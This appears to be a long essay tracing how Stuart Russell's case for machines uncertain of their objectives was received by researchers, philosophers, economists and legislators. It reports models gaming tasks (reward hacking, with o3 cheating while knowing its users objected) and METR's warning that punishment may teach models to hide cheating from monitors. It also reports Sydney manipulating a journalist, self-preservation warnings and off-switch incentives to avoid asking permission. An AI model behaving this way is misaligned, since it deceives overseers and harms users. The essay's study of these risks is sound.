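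Later research offers some support to both sides on whether engineers can correct bad objectives as they go. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), two Claude models from Anthropic never cheated, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, cheated in 13.9 per cent of runs. Developers can evidently do a great deal to prevent cheating, as Pinker and LeCun expected. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models cheated much less when the instructions ruled out a particular exploit or let them abandon an impossible task, though neither measure eliminated cheating. METR warns, however, that if developers punish a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, it may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. A rate of zero could then mean either that the developers had fixed the fault or that they had taught the model to hide it.

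The figures also don't show that cheating gets worse as models become more capable, which Russell's diagnosis would lead us to expect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, advises against pooling rates from different tasks and does not infer any general effect of scale. Models differ in training, prompting and design as well as in size. METR's results also vary widely by task. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the whole scoring function.

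None of these experiments tested a machine built on Russell's principles. But assistance games presuppose a machine whose goal is to serve people, and METR's questions to o3 illustrate why this assumption matters. On the tasks where o3 admitted to cheating, it could already tell that its users didn't want it to cheat. More uncertainty about their wishes, or more evidence of them, would not have helped unless o3 also acted on those wishes.

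## 2020 to 2026: what philosophers, lawyers and economists took from the argument

Philosophers who took up Russell's book mostly asked whether a machine ought to serve what people want, rather than whether it could learn what they want. The first of his three principles makes the realisation of human preferences the machine's only objective. This is open to dispute, even though the obvious alternative is a machine that overrules people for their own good. Someone may want a rival ruined. Others may want very little because they have learned to expect very little, or want something only because of years of advertising. And when two people want the same flat, the machine cannot work out who should get it just by learning more about them.

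Russell defines preferences broadly, as preferences over whole futures, so they include a person's concern for strangers, fairness and the natural world as well as self-interest. This definition resolves only some of the problems with relying on preferences. Preferences can still be malicious, shaped by resignation or manipulation, or in conflict with one another, and philosophers concentrated on these problems.

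### Six things a machine could follow

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asked what "aligned" might mean for one person and one machine. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguished six targets and found difficulties with all of them:

| The machine follows the person's | Gabriel's main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The machine may take them literally, as the god took Midas |
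| Expressed intentions | People can intend harm or be misinformed, and a very fast machine may have to act before anyone has formed an intention |
| Revealed preferences, meaning what their behaviour shows they prefer | People choose things that harm themselves or others, and some settle for too little |
| Informed preferences | A rational and well-informed person can still want to do harm |
| Interests or well-being | Stealing may be in my interest without being permissible |
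| Values | People disagree about them, and somebody has to choose |

Gabriel accepts Russell's diagnosis and uses the Midas story to reject aligning machines with plain instructions. He cites the 2016 paper on assistance games as an example of aligning them with revealed preferences instead, but he considers those preferences an inadequate guide. Ignorance or addiction can lead people to prefer things that harm them. People also have preferences about how others live, including their sexuality, and some of these are malicious. People adapt their preferences to misfortune as well. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had few opportunities may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone raised in comfort.

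Treating the assistance game as a revealed-preference theory is a little unfair. Russell's robot treats behaviour as evidence of what someone wants, and evidence can mislead. A robot that knows about addiction can watch a smoker buy cigarettes every morning and still conclude that she would rather quit. The objection about self-harm therefore has limited force. Resignation is a harder problem for Russell. Suppose a man who grew up poor sincerely prefers a future without schooling to one in which he makes the effort to get some. A robot that read his preferences perfectly would help him stay as he is, and more evidence would only make it more certain of what he prefers.

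Gabriel also doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values people choose later. Machines that maximise a total suit moral theories that do the same, such as utilitarianism, but fit poorly with rights, which are supposed to hold even when violating them would increase the total. The assistance game has this difficulty too. If a thousand people would each gain 0.01 from reading a neighbour's diary and the neighbour would lose 5, a machine that adds up preferences opens the diary, for a net gain of 5. Russell could rightly reply that the sum should include people's dislike of living among diary-readers, but the diary would then be safe only as long as enough people felt that way.

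Gabriel proposes looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. He considers three ways of finding them: an existing consensus on human rights, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society, and voting or other methods of social choice. A year later, in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) complained that most technical discussion still concerned one person and one machine, and asked for more thought about alignment with whole societies.

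None of this counts against making machines uncertain. A machine could be as unsure of the fair principles as Russell's is of people's preferences, and could ask for guidance in the same way. Gabriel distinguishes minimalist alignment, which ties a machine to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from maximalist alignment, which aims at the best scheme. Russell's public case is about safety, which needs only the minimalist kind, but his first principle requires the machine to *maximise* the realisation of preferences. The philosophers' objections mostly apply to that more ambitious aim, and he could probably give up much of it and keep his argument about control.

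### When there is no ranking to learn

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argued against treating preferences as basic. They describe four "preferentist" assumptions: that people roughly act to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that a machine serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a machine serving many should satisfy their preferences added together. They cite the 2016 paper as one of several methods that assume a person's preferences fit a utility function.

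A utility function ranks any two outcomes as equal or one as better than the other. People often can't rank their options this way. Someone deciding between nursing and music may think neither career is better but not regard them as equal, since an extra £100 a year for nurses would not make nursing the better choice. If so, she has no complete ranking, and Russell's robot will be uncertain among hypotheses that are all false, because each assumes she has one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people often construct their preferences from reasons and values at the moment of choice, in which case the robot would have no finished preferences to discover.

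Their criticism of how machines infer preferences is partly mathematical. Researchers commonly assume that the probability of a choice *c* follows

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β · E[U(*c*)]),

where E[U(*c*)] is the choice's expected utility and β measures how rational the person is. With two options worth 1 and 0, a person with β = 0 picks the better one half the time, a person with β = 1 picks it about 73 per cent of the time, and a person with β = 3 about 95 per cent. This allows for random slips. It doesn't allow for the systematic errors that psychologists have found, such as people's excessive fear of losses, and a machine using the formula may mistake such errors for wishes.

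The same formula has a worse problem. Changing the sign of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged, so the machine can't tell a fairly sensible person who wants U from one who wants the opposite and keeps choosing badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not reliably rule out interpretations like the second. Someone therefore has to give the machine assumptions about human nature in addition to evidence of behaviour.

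Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards suited to each machine's role, which the people affected should negotiate. A rough example is a good tax adviser, who works for her client but won't hide his income, and who can refuse without adding up the preferences of everyone in the country. A machine that followed such standards would be easier to hold to account than one that relies on a hidden estimate of humanity's wishes, since anyone could look up the standards. But tax advisers have had a long time to work out their standards, and general-purpose machines have no such tradition. Written standards are also incomplete, and a machine that treated them as complete would again have a fixed objective. The proposal therefore probably needs Russell's uncertainty, even though it drops his reliance on preferences.

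One can use assistance games to build helpful assistants and still reject them as an account of what machines in general should aim at, and Zhi-Xuan evidently saw no contradiction in this. *AssistanceZero*, a 2025 paper on scaling up assistance games, lists a 2024 paper by Zhi-Xuan and others among the earlier small-scale work on such games.

### What Russell says in reply

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that Russell raised many of these difficulties himself, including conflicts between people, antisocial preferences and preferences that change. *Human Compatible* spends most of a chapter on them. Russell proposes that the machine keep a separate model of each person's preferences, billions of them if necessary, and weigh those preferences against each other, rather than adopt one set of values, his own or anyone else's. He argues that the machine's actions should be judged by their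 consequences because people build machines to bring about consequences, and would have no use for a machine whose virtuous actions produced results they hated.

Russell relies on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 to weigh people's preferences against each other. It shows that if everyone's preferences meet the usual conditions of rationality, and the decision-maker never passes over an option that everyone prefers, the decision-maker must act as though maximising a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. It also assumes that people agree about the facts, and Andrew Critch, a researcher at Russell's centre, worked out how the result changes when they disagree.

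Suppose Alice and Bob share a robot that can decorate their house to only one person's taste. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, and Bob thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. If the robot tosses a coin, each has a 50 per cent chance of getting their way. If it promises to follow Alice should it rain and Bob otherwise, each believes they have a 90 per cent chance, so both prefer the promise. In general, a machine that makes the best bargain for everyone, judged by each person's own beliefs, will give more weight over time to people whose predictions come true. If it rains, Alice's weight relative to Bob's goes from 1:1 to 9:1. Both agreed to this in advance, but it is an uncomfortable rule for a society, since badly informed people would have less and less say in what machines do.

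Russell also takes from Harsanyi the view that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. A machine could therefore leave out sadistic preferences when it adds up what people want. Russell finds envy and pride harder to deal with, because they have the same mathematical form as sadism, in which one person gains when another is worse off. They are also very common, and a machine that ignored them would ignore much of what people want from a promotion or a large house.

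Russell's answer to the problem of changing preferences is to look at how people feel about the process that changes them. Someone may think that travel, argument or solitary reflection could improve what she wants, without knowing how her wants would change. She may also object to a company altering her wants to make them cheaper to satisfy. A machine could respect these "meta-preferences", which would rule out the kind of manipulation he attributes to social media. This would help less with a man who has adapted to poverty, because he may also distrust schooling that could change what he wants. Russell admits that people will disagree about which processes are neutral. Choosing between these processes is a moral judgement, which seems to support Gabriel's claim that no amount of behavioural data makes such judgements unnecessary.

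By 2025 Russell was presenting much of this as unfinished. On 27 February that year he spoke on "provably beneficial AI" at Oxford University, in a colloquium held jointly with a series on philosophy, law and politics. In his abstract, published in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ethics in AI Colloquium*, he described some of the open questions as familiar to moral philosophers and government regulators. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that he asked whether a machine should attend to its designer, its user, everybody or some weighted combination, how it should count future generations, and whether it should respect preferences that others have manipulated for their own benefit. He also criticised AI researchers for building in utilitarian assumptions without noticing. This criticism is similar to Gabriel's, though Russell's own theory includes a weighted sum.

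His host was Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law known for arguing that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. The nurse and musician case is an example. The commentators were Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who has advised the UK government on open data, and Caroline Green, who studies AI and human rights in health and social care. Cheng's account covers only Russell's talk and not their responses, so the event is evidence of little more than that philosophers and lawyers thought the proposal worth hearing.

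### Contracts with gaps in them

The assistance game had borrowed its contrast between an employee and a robot from economics. Within two years, one of its inventors returned to economics to develop the idea with a professor of law and economics. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a machine's reward function to a contract. In theory, an employer could write a complete contract, stating what the worker earns for every action in every circumstance, but in practice nobody can. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

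Economists have explained gaps in contracts in several ways, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in AI for most of these explanations. People can't think of every contingency, and they leave out unlikely ones to save on drafting costs. Some terms are useless because no court could verify whether they were met, much as engineers can't yet train a machine on some of the things they care about. The parties may also leave a gap deliberately, planning to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

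The comparison with incomplete contracts strengthens Russell's diagnosis more than another story about a robot would, because it draws on decades of research on competent people who had lawyers and money at stake and still failed to write down what they wanted. Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun had expected engineers to find and correct bad objectives. The history of contracts suggests that engineers would correct many of them but never all. It also shows that people live tolerably well with incomplete contracts, which gives Pinker and LeCun's view some support.

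The comparison also corrects the 2016 paper, which said that a robot has no desires of its own and so needs no incentives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a robot with a badly written reward function does have an interest that conflicts with its owner's. The robot benefits from the reward as written and the owner from the reward as intended, and each can gain at the other's expense. They call such machines "weakly strategic" and reserve "strongly strategic" for machines that could manipulate people or rewrite their own rewards. An assistance game removes the conflict only if engineers succeed in giving the machine the shared payoff.

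Economists also offer a remedy that Russell does not. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying people for what you can measure draws their effort away from what you can't. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they will teach to the test, so a flat salary may be better even though the scores are easy to count. This is a human version of Russell's argument about variables that an objective omits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers of self-driving cars might likewise reward speed less strongly than they could, so that a weak and unreliable signal about courtesy to other drivers still has some effect. I think the analogy is limited, because Holmström and Milgrom could assume that a teacher on a flat salary usually cares about children anyway. A machine has no such concern for others, so weakening its reward for speed won't make it courteous unless something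 else rewards courtesy.

Another idea borrowed from economics concerns whether people could recognise a machine of Russell's kind. A well-aligned machine loses much less than a badly aligned one when a person overrules it, so willingness to ask for guidance might signal good alignment, much as a degree signals ability to an employer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a badly aligned machine could fake this signal by asking constantly about matters on which it already agrees with its owner and never asking about the rest.

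Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take their main proposal from contract law. They borrow an example from earlier safety research, in which a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase is placed in its path, the robot knocks it over because it is rewarded only for carrying boxes. A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, because courts, custom, her reputation and her own sense of guilt add implied terms to the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can consult the same sources. They don't want designers to install a rule about vases, because the boxes might contain urgent medical equipment, or the vase might be sacred to the patients who need the equipment.

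This changes Russell's third principle in one respect, and is arguably the most useful amendment to his remedy that anyone outside computer science has suggested. His machine learns mainly from what individuals do, while theirs would also learn from institutions that have already settled many disputes between individuals. From a court's ruling on a broken vase, a machine could learn something about balancing two people's claims that it could not learn by watching either of them at home.

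Gabriel cites the paper when he says that a machine may need to understand culture and institutions to grasp what an instruction implies. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) uses the analogy with incomplete contracts to explain the alignment problem and connect it with the study of employment and democracy. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which grounds alignment in agreements that people would accept, lists the paper among its references. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count it among the criticisms of preferentism, along with a 2022 paper by the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit.

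This new line of work crosses disciplines and is fruitful in Kuhn's sense, but its value as evidence of Russell's influence is reduced for two reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield both belonged to Russell's centre when they wrote the paper, so insiders took the first step out of computer science. Ideas have also moved mostly from contract theory to AI research and philosophy, and in none of these works does an economist revise contract theory because of the assistance game.

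### A human rights blog and a Christian review

Writers further from the research took simpler ideas from the argument. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn’t turn on us?* (2018), discussing a House of Lords report on AI, repeated Russell's example of the coffee-fetching robot, but introduced it by claiming that any system capable of human-level tasks will "of necessity" prefer to go on existing. This attributes the preference to intelligence, whereas Russell attributes it to the fixed objective. A lawyer who accepted the blog's version would have no reason to look for a different way of specifying objectives, and might well conclude that the only safe course was to limit how intelligent machines become.

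AI and Faith's review of *Human Compatible* is more accurate. It gives all three principles, calls the second, about uncertainty, "especially critical", and reads Russell's diagnosis as one of pride. The reviewer argues, with a reference to Adam and Eve, that we would have to be nearly gods to state exactly what an all-powerful machine should optimise. This reading fits Russell's argument better than it may appear to, since he called the second principle "humility" in his TED talk. But the reviewer finds the flaw in the whole progression towards superintelligence, while Russell wants to build very capable machines once someone knows how to do it safely. Making those machines humbler would not answer the reviewer's objection if the sin is wanting to be like God.

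### Why a citation count would mislead

A citation count would treat most of these uses alike. Gabriel cites *Human Compatible* for a definition of value alignment, the Midas story and the idea of learning values from large bodies of data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite it to show that people who favour preferences already know about the difficulties. Neither paper adopts the book's first principle, but each would add one to its citation total. *Learning from Learning Machines* takes its account of incomplete contracts from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, so that citation counts towards their total. Academic databases also seldom include blogs, church reviews or speeches in Parliament.

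Sorting the citations by discipline would be of limited help. Gabriel's article is philosophy, but he wrote it as an employee of an AI company. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* draws heavily on economics but was presented at a conference on AI and ethics. A large count in philosophy could mean that philosophers had adopted Russell's remedy or that they cited it as a convenient statement of a view they rejected, and one would have to read the citing sentences to tell which.

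Technical uptake is easier to recognise, because a researcher who uses the assistance game has to build or prove something with it. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which Russell co-authored, describes earlier assistance games as small, with about ten or fewer parameters for what the person might want, simple grid worlds, and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. It moves the game to building structures in Minecraft, with roughly 10^400 possible goals, and adapts AlphaZero's search method so that the assistant can act while still unsure which structure its partner wants. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* extended the models again in 2026. This work is cumulative, though small compared with the training methods that the leading companies use. It has also advanced where the philosophers' objections matter least, because a person building a house in Minecraft has a definite house in mind, wishes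 no one harm, and doesn't share the assistant with anyone else.

### In the House of Lords

Members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, have had many chances to hear Russell's argument. He has given evidence to parliamentary committees, as UK Parliament transcripts record. PoliticsHome (2024) published an article by someone who had invited him to speak to peers at Westminster. In *Politicians must prepare for AI or face the consequences*, also written for PoliticsHome, Russell warned that nobody yet knows how to "retain power, forever, over machines more powerful than ourselves".

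In a debate on 25 May 2022, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired the Lords' committee on AI, praised Russell's second Reith Lecture, according to the debate record republished by Parallel Parliament (2022). Both the lecture and the point he drew from it were about lethal autonomous weapons. A weapon that finds and kills exactly the people it was meant to kill does not have the King Midas problem, and the case for banning it does not depend on Russell's argument that machines should be uncertain of their objectives.

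In July 2023 Lord Fairfax of Cameron gave a speech on the possible extinction of humanity. According to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), he said that two decades of effort had produced no consensus on alignment and control, and he named Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but not Russell. A peer could evidently arrive at the same fears without Russell, so it is risky to credit him whenever a politician worries about losing control of AI.

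The clearest use of Russell's argument came on 29 January 2026, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Clement-Jones credited Russell with the "control problem", which he phrased as "how do we maintain power over entities more powerful than us?" This is nearly the wording of Russell's article. He added, in the text on Parallel Parliament (2026), "That is why I joined the Global Call for AI Red Lines", a campaign for international limits on AI.

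Politicians rarely state a reason so directly, so this one deserves some weight. Clement-Jones had followed Russell's work for years, and he repeated a formulation that Russell favours. But Russell was not his only source, since he had just mentioned Bengio's warning that AI systems show signs of self-preservation. Bostrom had also written at length about a "control problem" in 2014, and Clement-Jones had been calling for international agreement on AI principles since 2018. Russell's question probably helped him explain a position he was already moving towards, which makes this a mixture of conceptual and symbolic use. He adopted the worry about control but did not mention Russell's reason for it, that people give machines fixed objectives.

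Other speakers gave different reasons. Lord Strasburger defined misaligned systems as ones "whose goals have been changed" so that they no longer match human interests, whereas in Russell's account the goals are wrong from the start. The Bishop of Hereford feared an intelligence that could devise its own goals. He quoted Thomas Aquinas's definition of love, "to will the good of another", and wanted a moratorium until designers could build such virtues into machines. Russell's first principle would also have a machine work only for the good of others, but he thinks it needs no virtues to do so.

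None of the eleven speakers in the debate mentioned machines that are uncertain of their objectives, even where the idea would have helped. Lord Markham, a Conservative, opposed a one-sided moratorium because North Korea or al-Qaeda might get to superintelligence first. He wanted heavy spending on research into "kill switches", the subject of Russell's off-switch argument, and said Britain could then offer the results to the world.

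## 2021 to 2023: from the Reith Lectures to the US Senate

Before the Lords debated a moratorium in 2026, Russell had explained his remedy to a much larger British audience in the 2021 Reith Lectures. The BBC has invited leading figures to give these annual radio lectures since 1948, to advance public understanding of a current issue. Russell was the first computer scientist chosen, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), a notice from his own centre. He spoke in Newcastle, Edinburgh, Manchester and London, and the lectures aired on Radio 4 and the World Service. In UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), a notice from Britain's public research funder, he complained that AI is everywhere in the media but "the opportunities for in-depth explanation are few".

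### One lecture in four

Russell devoted only one of the four lectures to his remedy. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, he began with the standard model and the danger of ill-considered objectives. He then spoke about autonomous weapons and about jobs, and turned to the design of safer machines in the last lecture, which aired on 22 December. The lecture on weapons, which Lord Clement-Jones later praised in Parliament, adds little to Russell's argument about objectives. The lecture on jobs also adds little, since a machine that served everyone's preferences well could still take most people's work.

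In the final lecture, Russell said that the EU had asked him whether it could turn Asimov's laws of robotics into real law. He called the laws illogical and unworkable and offered his three principles instead. He still expected companies to favour these principles out of commercial self-interest, but he wanted codes of conduct as well, because companies also have an incentive to get to market first.

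The lectures also reused the book's example of a machine that asphyxiates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. In a World Economic Forum interview at about that time, Russell explained that the machine finds a very efficient chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. If people add oxygen to the objective, the machine may poison the fish, and if they add the fish, it may kill the seaweed. Russell compared a machine that knew its objective was incomplete to someone sent for coffee in Paris who finds that the hotel charges 13 euros a cup and comes back to check.

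He told the interviewers that this approach applies everywhere, but that social media is probably the hardest case, because people may not object once an algorithm has changed their preferences. Someone an algorithm has turned into a neo-fascist thinks the new opinions are right and the old ones were deluded. Designers can't simply forbid the machine to change anyone's preferences, since reading a newspaper changes them too. This is awkward for Russell, because his remedy handles badly the example he used most often to show the public what is wrong with fixed objectives.

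The radio critics took up other parts of the argument. Church Times' *Radio review* (2021) described social media as a case of the problem Russell diagnoses, a machine pursuing its objective single-mindedly. A column in The Herald focused on the story of Rutherford and Szilard, and doubted that a prime minister who had just talked to business leaders about Peppa Pig was ready for the future. Neither mentioned Russell's remedy, but both were reviewing the first lecture, so the omission is weak evidence of how listeners received the remedy.

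The fullest response was Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), published on the day of the last broadcast. It sets out all three principles and explains them well, as a design for machines that keep checking whether they are doing the right thing and whether anyone wants them to stop. It also gives a good example of a badly chosen objective, from the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan. A machine told to sell more IVF treatment might encourage people to delay having children so that more of them would need IVF later.

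Prospect was less sure that the machines Russell feared were plausible. It repeated Steven Pinker's objection that they would have to be both brilliant and stupid, and wondered whether anyone could build a mind with all our abilities without also giving it feeling and empathy. It asked of Russell's remedy, "Will that work?", and answered only that Isaac Asimov's stories show how three rules for robots can go wrong. Russell told the World Economic Forum that his principles, unlike Asimov's, are for researchers and are not laws for a robot to consult. But he also called them a "homage to Asimov", so it was reasonable for a journalist to compare the two. The comparison took the place of better objections, such as that a robot will stop asking once it is confident enough.

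### Objectives that nobody chose

OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven months after the last lecture. On 25 July 2023 Russell appeared before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, along with Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* begins its account of the danger as Russell usually did, with the standard model, King Midas, and social media as his example of a system already in use.

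Russell was more careful about social media in his written testimony than in his opening statement. In the World Economic Forum interview he had called the evidence suggestive but "not conclusive", because the companies keep their data to themselves. In the written testimony he said that theory and simulations suggest the algorithms manipulate users, but acknowledged that nobody outside the companies can run large experiments to check. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records him telling senators in his opening statement, without qualification, that the algorithms had learned to maximise clicks "by manipulating human users and polarizing societies".

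The new part of the testimony concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers train them to imitate human writing. Russell points out that a writer's goals guide the choice of every word. The writer may be trying to sell a product, win an election or persuade a reader to marry them. He thinks it reasonable to expect a model that imitates these choices to pick up the goals behind them, much as a model trained on several languages learns to use each one separately. Something in a conversation may then trigger one of the goals, and the model will choose its words to achieve it.

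His example is "Sydney", an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had built into its search engine. It told the journalist Kevin Roose, for page after page, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose tried to switch the conversation to garden rakes, but Sydney kept returning to the subject of love. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts.

One strange conversation is weak evidence for the theory, because a model could write like a lovesick character without wanting anything. Russell's own testimony gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. He says that ChatGPT may not be answering questions "in the usual sense", because it does not seem to consult a consistent picture of the world. If so, Sydney may not have been trying to win Roose's affection in the usual sense. Russell wrote that models "may absorb" human goals, but he told the senators that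 they "probably absorb" them. Though enough to worry a legislator, his more modest claim was much safer: nobody knew what objectives these systems had.

It also changes his argument. Midas knows what he wished for and can see what his wording left out. The developers of a language model choose its training objective, predicting human text, but this tells them little about what the finished system will try to do. Nobody has stated a goal for the system itself, right or wrong. Russell still says in his testimony's opening account of AI that machines' objectives are "of course, provided by us". In a second statement that December, he wrote that they are "typically provided by us", which allows for exceptions such as language models.

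The rest of the diagnosis still holds, at least for future systems. A capable machine with a goal of its own has the same reason to resist interference wherever the goal came from. This applied less to the chatbots of 2023, because on Russell's account their goals needn't be consistent. The same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. It would also be hard for a chatbot to base a long-term plan on a goal that lasts only until the end of a conversation.

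### Whether uncertainty still helps

Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. This does not obviously help with language models, where the trouble is that people are unsure what objective the machine has. The robot in the off-switch model waits for its owner's decision only because its objective is the owner's good. Suppose instead that an action is worth 10 to the machine whatever the owner thinks of it, and that the owner will refuse permission with probability *q*. Acting without asking is worth 10 and asking is worth 10(1 − *q*), so any chance of a refusal is a reason not to ask, however unsure the machine is of the owner's preferences.

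Russell seems to accept this. In *AI*, a talk to other safety researchers, Russell (2024) said that uncertainty would avoid "at least the first problem", badly specified objectives. He called training machines to imitate people "a fundamental mistake" because it produces systems that pursue human goals for themselves instead of helping people pursue them. For example, he considers it "perfectly deviant" for a machine to want to get married, though the wish is normal in a person.

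Assistance games could still solve the problem if developers used them to build a different kind of machine whose only goal from the beginning was to serve people. That would mean giving up the method that had made ChatGPT possible. Russell told the Senate that he saw no obvious way to fix the core problems of imitation without abandoning the idea that language models in their present form were a good route to general-purpose AI. He thought this unlikely soon, because investors were putting billions of dollars a month into such projects. In the 2024 talk he admitted that his field was not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy an assistance-game machine instead, so the remedy had little to offer the companies building the systems he was worried about.

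### What he asked Congress to do

Most of Russell's proposals would apply to any dangerous product. In the written testimony he asked for:

- licences for companies that provide AI, and a register of systems, hardware and possibly the largest training runs
- removal from the market of any system that behaves unacceptably, for example by copying itself, breaking into other computers, defaming real people or explaining how to make biological weapons
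- a reliable mechanism for shutting down a system and all its copies, which the provider must use if the system starts to replicate itself
- a new federal agency that could write rules as the technology changed, without waiting for another act of Congress

He also wanted access for researchers to the companies' data, a right for people to know when they are talking to a machine, and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill. He answered the complaint that licensing is a burden by comparing AI with restaurants. Food safety experts had told him that there were far more regulations about sandwiches than about AI. Restaurants need about ten permits to open in the United States, yet some 50,000 new ones open every year.

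These proposals suit the new version of his diagnosis better than the old one. An inspector can establish that a system has copied itself onto another computer, but can't review an objective that nobody can find. Russell took the shutdown mechanism from guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had published in 2018, and it is quite different from the off switch in his own theory. It has to work whether or not the machine has an incentive to allow it, so it is closer to Ryan Carey's separate shutdown module, which is a sensible design for systems whose goals are unknown.

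Assistance games appear near the end, under research, where Russell lists four lines of work on AI that is safe by design. The first covers systems that learn human preferences, and assistance games are one of three examples. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they would rank highly. The third is Anthropic's "constitutional AI", in which a model judges its own answers against written principles. The second line of work is "formal oracles", which can only draw logically or probabilistically sound conclusions and so can't deceive anyone. The remaining two are systems built from parts that engineers understand and mathematical methods for proving that software is correct.

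In a footnote, Russell then says that assistance games provide a general theoretical framework for safe AI, but that the technology is "far from sufficiently well developed to provide a required template". He was thus telling lawmakers not to mandate his own remedy yet. He expected that provably safe systems would arrive eventually and that the law could then require them.

The same footnote describes learning from human feedback as a special case of an assistance game. It is surprising that Russell claims credit for this method, because elsewhere in the testimony he compares it and constitutional AI to nuclear power stations that "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". He would probably reply that the special case leaves out the features that matter. As he describes the method, a system learns a measure of what makes a good answer and then trains to score well on it. The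 system learns from people, as his third principle requires, but nothing makes it stay unsure of its goal or ask for guidance when in doubt. Even so, this was the only version of the idea that companies were using on a large scale, and Russell considered it unsafe.

His proposals might have promoted the remedy indirectly. He argued at the hearing that a company could go out of business if the government recalled its system until the company could show that the fault would never recur. Companies would then have a strong incentive to understand their machines, or to redesign them to be understandable. But a company might choose any of the four lines of research, or might just get better at filtering its model's answers.

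On 6 December 2023 Russell contributed to a Senate forum on the risks of AI. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) repeated the King Midas problem and the warning about unknown objectives, but concentrated on one principle, that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously that a system is safe before they release it. Because "safe" is too vague to prove, he asked for proof that a system would not cross certain "red lines", such as copying itself, revealing classified information or defaming real people. In July he had mostly wanted the government to remove systems after they did such things. He also wanted regulators to be able to shut down every copy of an open-source system, which anyone can download and run.

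It is hard to see how a developer could have met this standard with a language model, since Russell says in the same statement that its workings are largely impossible to understand. He later built on the idea when he called for certification. The December statement does not mention assistance games or machines that are uncertain of their objectives, and it refers readers to the July testimony for research directions. Neither document's executive summary mentions objectives.

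### What the senators took up

The July hearing lasted a little over two hours. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired it, drew on the written testimony, quoting Rutherford's remark about moonshine and repeating Russell's joke that humanity had answered Alan Turing's warning about machines taking control with an out-of-office email. Russell tells the Rutherford story to warn against assuming that general-purpose AI will never arrive. Blumenthal drew a different lesson from it. He cited the Manhattan Project and the moon landing, and concluded that "we know how to do big things", including controlling AI.

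The senators responded to Russell's main points as follows:

| Russell's point | What happened at the hearing |
|---|---|
| A new agency and licensing | Blumenthal supported both before Russell spoke |
| Removing systems from the market | Blumenthal agreed, but wanted stronger enforcement because consumers often ignore recalls |
| A shutdown mechanism | Blumenthal credited Russell, noted that Microsoft called the idea "safety brakes", and asked whether the law should require it |
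| Researchers' access to data | Amy Klobuchar asked Russell why it mattered, in support of a bill she already backed |
| Fixed or unknown objectives | No senator asked about them |
| Machines uncertain of their objectives | Nobody mentioned them |

Many of the questions were about elections, faked recordings and scams. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, was more interested in who owned the technology, in the supply of chips from Taiwan, and in Kenyan workers whom contractors had paid as little as $1.46 an hour to screen violent and abusive text for ChatGPT. Marsha Blackburn, another Republican, asked about privacy and about musicians whose work AI might copy.

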